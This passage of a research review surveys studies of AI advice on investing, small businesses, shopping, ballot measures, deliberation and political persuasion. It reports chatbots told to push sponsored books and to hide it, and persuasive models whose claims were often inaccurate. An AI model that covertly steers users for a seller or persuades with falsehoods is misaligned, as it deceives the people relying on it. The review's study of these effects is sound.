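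*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025, *PLOS ONE*) found that advice from ordinary language models increased the risk of private investors' portfolios on all five dimensions examined, including concentration in particular countries and industries, and chasing recent trends. Attempts to correct the bias only partly worked. The researchers suggest that the models had learned common investor mistakes from their training data. If so, an investor who asked a model for a second opinion would get those same mistakes back.

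King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes nearly the opposite problem. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did. Over 20 years, this caution could cost an investor as much as £42,000 per £100,000, with little reduction in long-term volatility. Both findings can be true, since a portfolio can have too little in shares and still concentrate those shares in one country. Human advisers were not clearly better, because their fees took much of the extra return.

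For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would use to get help with spending, saving and investing, then simulated what would happen to households that took the resulting advice. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, following it would bring people closer to the patterns that standard economic models recommend. But the advice relied on rules of thumb. For example, it told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings.

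A typical prompt asked where to invest $50 and then $25 a month, without mentioning debts, age or retirement plans. According to MIT Sloan, the models did better with detailed prompts that stated assumptions about income, risk and retirement, which few ordinary people write. An investor who leaves out their debts is like a patient who doesn't say where it hurts, but the investor may take decades to discover the mistake. The households were also simulated, so nobody knows how many real ones would have followed the advice.

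### A mentor for small businesses

Small businesses should be a good setting for AI advice, because owners live on the profits and can count their takings every week. Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues tested this in a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Some entrepreneurs received a standard business guide, while others could use WhatsApp to consult an AI mentor based on OpenAI's GPT-4.

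On average, the mentor made no difference to revenues and profits. But in the working paper, entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well performed about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling performed about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the weaker performers tended to ask about harder problems.

Advice on a hard problem may be worse, or harder for the user to judge and carry out. A successful shopkeeper can ignore advice to expand in a way that doesn't suit the neighbourhood, while one who is short of money may spend what is left following it. The researchers did not choose the questions at random, so this explanation is tentative. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the wider research, also finds that AI can expand entrepreneurs' capabilities or erode them, depending partly on which tasks they hand over.

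These owners had real money at stake and five months of results to learn from, yet the weaker ones still did worse. They may not have been able to tell from their monthly takings whether a particular piece of advice had hurt them, because a new competitor or a bad harvest can also reduce takings.

### Shopping with an assistant

The largest trials involve shoppers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven experiments that a large international online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. In one, 44,614 shoppers asked for help before buying. Some got an AI chatbot that could answer in any language. The rest got an automatic message saying that no help was available, which was the retailer's normal practice. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, almost entirely because more people bought something.

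That comparison favors the chatbot, since shoppers may have left in annoyance when nobody answered. In another test, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. Combining AI with human staff raised spending by 11.5% over staff alone, although the evidence for that figure is weaker. In other experiments, AI raised sales by 2.9% when it interpreted searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, and by 2.1% when it wrote product descriptions.

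Higher sales benefit shoppers only if they are glad they bought. The best evidence of that is returns over the following year and customers' ratings, and neither got worse in any experiment that measured it. Returns fell by 3.9% when AI wrote the product descriptions and by 11.4% when it wrote some of the marketing messages. Returns don't capture all disappointment, though, because many people keep a disappointing $10 purchase when returning it is too much trouble. Newer and less active customers gained the most from AI, a more encouraging pattern than among the Kenyan businesses.

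Independent assistants such as ChatGPT also influence what people look at. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at 20 large online retailers. Among those who had not visited the store in the past week, visits to a product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers that named it. About 89% of visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant, and more than half followed a web search. Many shoppers kept browsing once they reached the store, so the assistant's answer was often only the start of their research. The study did not measure whether they bought better products, and its authors work for a company, Scrunch AI.

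### When a seller controls the advice

A shopper who takes bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Suppose two washing machines are equally good but one costs $100 more, and an assistant recommends the more expensive one because its maker pays for the recommendation. The machine works well for ten years. Its owner is satisfied, leaves a good review, and never learns that the extra $100 was wasted. Shoppers learn about the product they bought but hardly anything about the ones they passed over, just as voters never see how the losing candidate would have governed.

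The seller, by contrast, gets excellent feedback because it can count every sale and compare thousands of conversations. It can then keep whichever wording sells best, so stakes and feedback make the assistant better at selling.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far such an assistant can steer people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue of real titles. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

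| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

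Moving a book up the list had little effect, but a persuasive conversation nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices. Labels did not significantly weaken the effect. Secrecy reduced the sponsor's sales somewhat, though a company worried about its reputation might accept that because so few people noticed. Results were similar for all five models.

Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those a chatbot had tried to persuade, but most did not change their decision. A retailer monitoring returns would therefore have seen little sign of a problem, which limits what stable returns can prove about the earlier retail experiments.

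This may be partly because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were as good on average as the others and there was little to regret. Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment shows what can happen when the promoted product is worse. The book experiment also offers only modest support for the idea that chatbots help shoppers. Chatbot users enjoyed the experience more than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

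Both experiments instructed the chatbot to sell, and an assistant that works for its user may behave differently. But companies do face commercial pressure to make assistants sell. Documents cited in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) show that OpenAI introduced purchases within ChatGPT in September 2025 and announced tests of advertising in February 2026. Advertising need not change the answers, but it gives the company paying customers whose interests differ from the user's.

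Nobody knows how much shoppers would lose in practice. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes an experiment to help find out. Visitors to real shops would talk to an assistant that puts the buyer first, the same assistant with instructions to sell, or a model trained for sales. Researchers would then compare sales, returns, complaints and poor matches between customer and product.

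### Whether the gains follow the feedback

If feedback makes AI advice useful, the benefits should be greatest where results arrive soonest and are easiest to interpret. This gives a rough ranking of the five kinds of decision, although health is hard to place because a burn gives much quicker feedback than high blood pressure does.

| Decision | Typical feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Days or weeks; clear about faults and fit | Higher sales and no more returns, but no better fit in the book experiment |
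| Small business | Weeks or months; blurred by luck and competitors | No average gain; strong businesses gained and weak ones lost |
| Health | Days to years; many complaints clear up anyway | No better than usual sources in the Oxford trial |
| Careers and relationships | Months or years; the alternative stays unknown | No lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies |
| Investing | Often decades; hidden by market movements | 24 points more good choices or 29 points fewer, depending on the chatbot's instructions |

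The gains do not follow this order, since the largest measured improvement in decisions came in investing, where real-life feedback is worst. The fund chatbot succeeded because it had all the facts it needed and, in half the cases, instructions that matched the user's interests. The Oxford chatbots lacked the facts they needed, and the sponsored book chatbots served someone else's interests.

Feedback may still be useful. It should help mainly by teaching people which advice to trust, and that takes repeated use. Most of the trials observed a single conversation, and investors in the fund experiment made their only choice before they saw any results. The outcomes also can't be compared precisely, since a 16% rise in sales and a 24-point rise in correct choices measure different things. The fund experiment used GPT-5 mini, while the Oxford and well-being trials used older models such as GPT-4o,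 which may also explain some of the pattern. A better test would give people the same assistant for months of similar decisions and tell only half of them how each decision turned out.

The trials so far support the claim that assistants can substantially improve private decisions when they know the user's situation and act in the user's interest. Neither condition is unique to private decisions. An assistant can read a ballot measure as easily as a table of fees, and voters, like patients, can leave out relevant facts.

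### Choices that feedback cannot settle

For some private decisions, even perfect feedback would not reveal whether the advice was right. In the philosophical paper *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) divides choices into easy, hard and transformative ones. He assumes an ideal AI that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so the limits he describes would remain even if assistants made no mistakes.

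In an *easy* choice, a person can in principle rank the options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Whether to carry an umbrella is an easy choice, and so was the choice between the two funds, even though a third of investors got it wrong. AI can help by finding options, supplying probabilities or saving time. A person trying shellfish for the first time might learn from it that about 3% of people are allergic. Over many such choices, better forecasts lead to better results, and feedback can show the improvement.

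In a *hard* choice, neither option is better than the other, but they are not equally good. Villiger's example is someone deciding whether to become a physician or a philosopher. Helping others and pursuing truth are different kinds of value, and for this person neither outweighs the other. The person can still choose for a reason by committing to one of them, for instance by deciding to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's health. A conversation with an assistant may prompt that commitment. But there is no correct answer for the assistant to find, and a happy career in medicine would not prove that choosing philosophy would have been a mistake.

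A *transformative* choice changes the person who makes it. People who have never had children cannot fully know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. Someone who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home. If they are then glad they had a child, they are judging by their new values, not the ones they had when they decided. An assistant could collect the experiences of thousands of parents, but Villiger argues that their satisfaction can't be converted into a prediction for one person, because there is no common scale for comparing how much different people value things.

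Even in easy choices, users' satisfaction can be a misleading measure of how well a system serves them. Villiger discusses an argument by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin that a recommendation system can become more accurate by changing its users' tastes. Someone who keeps watching the thrillers that a streaming service suggests may grow to like thrillers. The service's predictions then look better and the viewer reports being happier, but the service is no better at finding what the viewer originally wanted.

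Many of the career and relationship questions that participants discussed in the UK well-being trial probably involved hard or transformative choices, which is another reason their later mood is weak evidence of the advice's quality. Ballots also involve different kinds of choices. For some Oakland voters, the value judgement behind Measure A may be a hard choice, in which case committing to either side is not an error that feedback could correct.

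## Trials of AI help for voters and deliberating groups

An assistant can improve a private decision when it has the relevant facts and works for its user. Several research teams have built such assistants for voters and tested them during election campaigns. People generally learned from them, but researchers have found it much harder to show that anyone voted better as a result.

### A chatbot for ballot measures

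California's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures was 144 pages long. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) tested whether a chatbot could make the same information more useful. They assigned each of 1,463 California voters one of three measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could read the guide's pages on their measure online, and the other half could question BallotBot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that took its answers from the guide. Everyone then answered five quiz questions with their source open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer.

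| Outcome | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions correct | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions correct | 76% | 89% |
| Looked up another measure after the survey | 7% | 12% |
| Reopened the source during the next week | 13% | 14% |
| Quiz score a week later, without the source | 66% | 66% |
| Reported voting on the measure | 85% | 84% |

The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on questions answered in the first page or two of the guide, but it cut mistakes on the harder ones by more than half. Its users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer. Ash and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users judged their own performance better. But mistakes and overconfident mistakes fell by almost the same proportion, so users may simply have had fewer wrong answers to be certain about.

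About 35% of the queries were quiz questions that users had pasted in, so the quiz partly tested the chatbot instead of the voter. A week later, when neither group had access to its source, the chatbot group no longer had an advantage. That may not matter much to a voter who fills in a ballot at home and can keep the assistant open, just as a shopper doesn't need to memorise the running costs of washing machines. But someone who wants to argue about a measure with a neighbour needs to remember something about it.

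BallotBot made people more curious. When the researchers invited participants to look into a question of their own, without payment, BallotBot users spent about 44 seconds on it, compared with 25 for readers of the guide, but they were no more likely to find an answer. Few people in either group went back to their source after the survey, even though the researchers sent them a reminder with a link. Downs's theory of rational ignorance would predict this, although some participants may have felt they already knew enough.

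The researchers also asked participants how much they would have to be paid to answer one more question. Among people who had known little about their measure, BallotBot lowered the average amount from 47 cents to 41, but only if they had first seen their quiz score. The effect is small and comes from a subgroup, but it fits the idea that people need feedback to recognise a useful source. Voters rarely get such feedback on the choices they make on a ballot.

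The trial was too small to show whether BallotBot changed how people voted. The minimum wage measure lost by 2.7 percentage points, so it would have passed if about 1.3% of those voting on it had switched from no to yes. BallotBot's estimated effect on support for the measure was one point, with a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction. BallotBot could also improve people's votes without changing total support, since the facts might lead equal numbers of supporters and opponents to switch to votes that suit them better.

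### Matching votes to views

An experiment with another chatbot came closer to measuring the quality of votes. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. During the 2024 campaign, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either this guide or their preferred source of election information. Those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. The candidates they chose also matched their policy preferences more closely.

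This match is the closest any of these trials came to measuring decision quality, but it can improve either because voters switch candidates or because they adjust their views to fit a candidate they already like. It also leaves out candidates' honesty and competence, which many voters care about more than any single policy. The stronger intention to vote may not have led to more voting, since BallotBot had no detectable effect on reported turnout.

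Participants rated the guide as accurate and unbiased. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports a separate national survey, which found many American adults open to using AI for voting information, although worries about accuracy and bias persisted. The research team includes a Ballotpedia director and the chief executive of VoteMate, a nonprofit whose assistant the team plans to test next, so independent replication would be valuable.

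A *voting advice application* matches a voter's stated policy views to parties or candidates, usually through a long questionnaire. These tools tend to attract people who already follow politics. Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez therefore built one that converses with users about the issues they care about and draws its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party, and published the results in *PNAS* in December 2025.

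Macdonald (2026) reports for the University of Toronto that the chatbot improved participants' knowledge of party positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. It had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi suggests that American politics is so polarised that young people may not want to align with a party even when they know what it stands for.

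Older questionnaires have produced nearly the opposite pattern. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, a paper on how matching tools influence people, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies with more than 70,000 users in nine countries. The questionnaires significantly affected turnout and vote choice but increased knowledge only modestly. In experiments during the UK's 2024 general election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues also found that such a tool shifted users' party preferences towards its advice and lastingly improved their knowledge of how close they were to each party.

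One possible reason is that a questionnaire shows users which party fits them best, while a conversation about party positions leaves them to work that out. Another is that many of the older studies come from countries with several serious parties, where a voter can switch to a similar one. An unaffiliated American has only two realistic options in most contests and may already know which is less bad. If the first explanation is right, designers could make the chatbot more influential by having it name a party, but then errors in the matching would also change votes.

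### Chatbots compared with search engines

Most voters who want facts already have a search engine. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment comparing AI assistants with search engines among 1,147 people in the UK. Each participant researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used a search engine, while others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. Before and after the research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics, so the two they had not researched served as a comparison.

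Doing research, whether with chatbots or search, made people agree slightly more with the true statements and slightly less with the false ones, and the two methods worked about equally well. But the title's "as effectively" slightly overstates the evidence. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in their statistical model as negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, but the plausible range was −0.09 to 0.13, so either method could have a modest advantage.

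In further trials with 1,711 people, GPT-4o had about the same effect on these beliefs even when researchers told it to agree with the user or to argue for one side. This is mildly reassuring about *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the participants' task was to research facts, and a voter looking for reassurance would ask different questions.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found similar results in two nationally representative American experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People assigned to ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people assigned to Google. Participants who directly engaged with ChatGPT understood the material better than Google users, but people who accept an offer of help may be more attentive to begin with.

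The Oxford medical trial also found chatbots no better than the sources people normally use, mostly Google. So there is little evidence so far that assistants, compared with search engines, help patients more than they help voters.

Assistants also saved much less time in these trials than the earlier illustration of Downs's rule assumed, which was a cut of 97.5%, from an hour's research to a minute and a half. In the UK trial, chatbot users took an average of 17.9 minutes and searchers took 19.8, a saving of about 10%. BallotBot users saved a similar share of their time on the harder questions and were slower on the easy ones. Participants in a paid study may keep reading for as long as they think the researchers expect, so voters at home might save more. But if the true saving is closer to 10% than to 97.5%, even altruistic voters have little new reason to do research.

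### Correcting false beliefs

Some voters already hold firm beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that personalised conversations with an AI chatbot led to sizeable and lasting reductions in people's belief in conspiracy theories. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to the particular evidence that convinced someone.

However, the user has to be willing to listen. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers warned some participants that the AI was politically biased. The warning made conversations about people's misconceptions less persuasive. It also reduced participants' trust in chatbots and their willingness to use one again to challenge their opinions. A politician who dislikes an assistant's corrections can therefore weaken them by calling the assistant biased, without rebutting them.

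Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested *prebunking*, which means refuting a rumour before people encounter it. In the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 5,432 registered voters. Some received AI-written material that refuted claims about non-citizens swinging elections or "ghost voters" on the electoral rolls. The rest received material about other topics, such as planning when to vote. About nine in ten participants discussed their material with a chatbot, and the others read it as an article. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

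The researchers measured agreement with the rumours on a scale from 0 to 10. After participants read the articles, the comparison group's agreement had risen by 0.19 points and the prebunked group's had fallen by 0.13. This 0.32-point difference had shrunk to 0.20 when the researchers contacted participants again after the election. The difference was small compared with the gap between the parties, since Democrats had started at about 2.5 and Republicans at about 7. Participants' belief in rumours that their material had not covered fell further, by nearly half a point, perhaps because they had not just read articles promoting those rumours.

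Prebunking also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but the groups did not clearly differ after the election. By then, Trump's victory had shifted Republicans' confidence by about one point relative to Democrats', several times as much as prebunking had.

The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. The article group had only 624 participants, so the trial could have failed to detect a small difference. But there is no sign that voters need a conversation to benefit from this kind of correction, and an election office could print the same text on a postcard.

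Some of these participants changed their minds even though they had nothing to lose by being wrong. This is not strong evidence against Caplan's theory of rational irrationality, which mainly predicts that voters will avoid such corrections when they can. These participants could not avoid the correction because the researchers had put it in front of them.

### Finding common ground

An assistant can also work for a group. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that mediates between people who disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

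Each member of a small group, typically five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised drafts for a final vote.

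Suppose five Oakland neighbours are discussing the college tax, and the system has drafted three statements: renew it, let it lapse, or renew it for three years with an audit. Two neighbours rank renewal first, the audit second and lapsing last. Two rank them in reverse. The fifth prefers the audit, then renewal. In a simple vote, the audit would come last with one supporter. But three of the five neighbours prefer it to renewal, and three prefer it to letting the tax lapse. A method that compares the statements in pairs, such as the Schulze method, therefore chooses the audit. In tests that removed parts of the system, this simulated election contributed most to members' approval of the statements.

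To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one participant acted as mediator. These mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. In other groups, members preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time.

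Members also agreed more with one another after the AI-mediated discussions, whereas people who simply exchanged opinions did not. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. Tessler, Evans and colleagues later noted in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. The extra weight may help win over people who would otherwise reject a compromise, but it departs from counting everyone equally.

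A group can agree on a bad decision. If the colleges need nine years of funding to recover, the neighbours' three-year compromise could be worse for them than either of the other options. The experiments also had no known right answer for scoring the statements, and the groups did not have to live with any policy they endorsed. Some critics reject consensus as an aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

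The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, but *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that AI mediation doesn't reduce the work for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In experiments with the machine, each question took about 15 minutes. At that rate, discussing all ten statewide measures on California's 2024 ballot would take two and a half hours.

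A member of a group of five has more reason to make that effort than one voter among millions, but many people may not join. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, describes a study in which people were less willing to take part when they learned AI would be involved, especially if they were already sceptical of it. If sceptics stay away, even a fair mediator will produce common ground for an unrepresentative group.

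### Accepting a decision after losing

Even a well-made collective decision usually leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as legitimate *losers' consent*. In the experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. However each person voted, the researchers told them the group had decided the other way.

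Some participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart that placed interviewees by their predicted support for each proposal, and could listen to clips of interviewees describing their experiences. Some did both, some only one and some neither, which let the researchers separate the effect of being interviewed from the effect of the chart and clips.

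The chart had a large effect on people who had not been interviewed, raising their trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by the result also seemed to rise, by 0.34, though this estimate is less certain. Their support for the policies barely changed, so they had come to accept the decision without being persuaded that it was right.

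The interview made people feel more heard but did little else on its own. It also seemed to weaken the chart's effect on trust, to about 0.18 standard deviations among those interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, inviting citizens to contribute at length could backfire when the decision goes against them.

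The researchers had also selected the people on the chart so that their average opinion matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly favoured it. The participants therefore placed more trust in an outcome fixed in advance. This was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing, but it shows that how legitimate a decision feels is a poor measure of its quality. A government could use the same kind of chart to win acceptance for a bad decision.

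### From informed voters to better results

These trials contradict the claim that AI cannot help with collective decisions because voters have too little at stake. BallotBot's users learned from it when offered 20 cents a question, and participants in other trials gave up some false beliefs with no reward for accuracy. Low stakes evidently don't stop people from using good information once they have it. But the researchers paid people to take part and chose a tool for them, so participants did not have to decide whether to look for information, the step at which rational ignorance should matter most.

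They had also chosen which sources the tools could use. BallotBot didn't answer about 11% of queries, often because the retrieved text lacked the information. A general assistant would probably have answered many of these from other sources, sometimes wrongly, as when Claude misdescribed the effect of abstaining on Measure A. Erikson (2026) reports in the Tech Policy Press article *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties in the 2025 Dutch election. Good results from a carefully restricted tool therefore may not hold for the assistants most people have on their phones.

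Voluntary use matters even more for elections than for shopping, because a shopper who uses a good assistant gets a better washing machine even if nobody else uses one. Suppose that 45% of a large electorate would vote for the option that serves it better, and that a tool like BallotBot makes each user 14 percentage points more likely to do so. That is a generous reading of a quiz score, and it ignores any errors that users of the same tool would share. If everyone used the tool, the better option's share would rise to 59% and it would win. If only 14% used it, about the share who reopened BallotBot when use was optional, the better option would get 47% and still lose.

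## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

The voter guides and chatbots in the previous trials were mostly meant to inform people. In persuasion experiments, researchers tell an AI which side to argue for and measure how far it moves people's opinions. A single conversation can have a large effect, often ten points or more on a 100-point scale. But the researchers make sure the conversation takes place, and voters at home may never start one.

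### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their opinion, for example from 0 (strongly against a tax) to 100 (strongly for it). Researchers then randomly assign some to talk with an AI that argues for the tax, and others to a control conversation about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone rates the tax again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference between their final ratings measures the effect of the arguments. Without the control group, researchers could mistake the effect of answering the same question twice for persuasion. Some researchers also contact participants weeks or months later to see how much of the shift remains.

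How many votes a 10-point shift on such a scale would change depends on how many voters start near the middle. If everyone moved up 10 points, only those who started between 40 and 50 would switch from no to yes. They might be 3% of voters in a presidential election but 25% on an obscure ballot measure. Some studies therefore also ask people how they would vote, although their answers minutes after a conversation may not match what they do on election day.

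### Candidates and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion by AI in three national elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI focused on the policy or personal quality that the participant had called most important. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, and a smaller one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

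| Contest | Gap on the 100-point scale between people who talked to opposing AIs | Gap in stated votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, president | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, federal election | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round for president | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Massachusetts measure, people without extreme views | 22.7 | Not reported |

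These gaps combine the effects of both AIs, so each AI alone moved people less. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

AI moved opinions on the Massachusetts psychedelics ballot measure nearly eight times as far as it moved opinions on the presidential race. This is probably because Americans had been hearing about Trump and Harris for years, while few people in Massachusetts had likely thought much about psychedelics policy. Opinions about a college tax like Measure A may be just as easy to move.

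Most of the persuasive effect depended on the AI's use of facts and evidence. When the researchers told the AI to avoid them, the gap between opposing AIs fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made no clear difference in Poland.

The researchers contacted the American participants again more than a month later. People whose opinions had moved kept about a third of the change on average. But when the researchers compared the two groups again, the remaining gap in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison is a weak test of whether the effect lasted, because the initial American effect was small and 16% of participants didn't return.

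Another AI rated the arguments' accuracy from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump arguments scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris ones. Twelve other models showed the same pattern. The gap between right and left was only about 3 points in Canada and 6 in Poland, and arguments for and against psychedelics were about equally accurate. A politically balanced panel of Americans broadly agreed with the checker's verdicts. However, the published examples show that the checker penalised slant as well as falsehood. It gave zero both to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, although neither contained much that could be checked. Part of the American gap may therefore reflect disagreement about the candidates' characters.

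### What makes a model persuasive

A second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* at the same time, looked at what makes some AIs more persuasive than others. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and varied the models, their training and their instructions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition.

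| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Training an open model to choose its most persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

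For the second change, the researchers trained another model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a campaign with little money could do the same.

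The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. Across the instructions the researchers compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than presenting a lot of evidence.

The checkers rated 81% of claims across the whole study as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts, and 78% of the time under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. That AI made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. So people who talked to it heard roughly 15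 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of 5 and 1.

The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply two dozen supporting facts runs out of true ones. If so, developers could make persuasive AI more accurate without making it much less persuasive. This would help honest campaigners, but it wouldn't stop others from presenting only the facts that favor their side.

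About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

### Debaters, canvassers and real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people, which the results above don't show. It compared several leading models with people who had strong reasons to win. Some were the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

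| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight more hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

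The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. The advantage may therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, because nobody can make 37 claims aloud in a few minutes.

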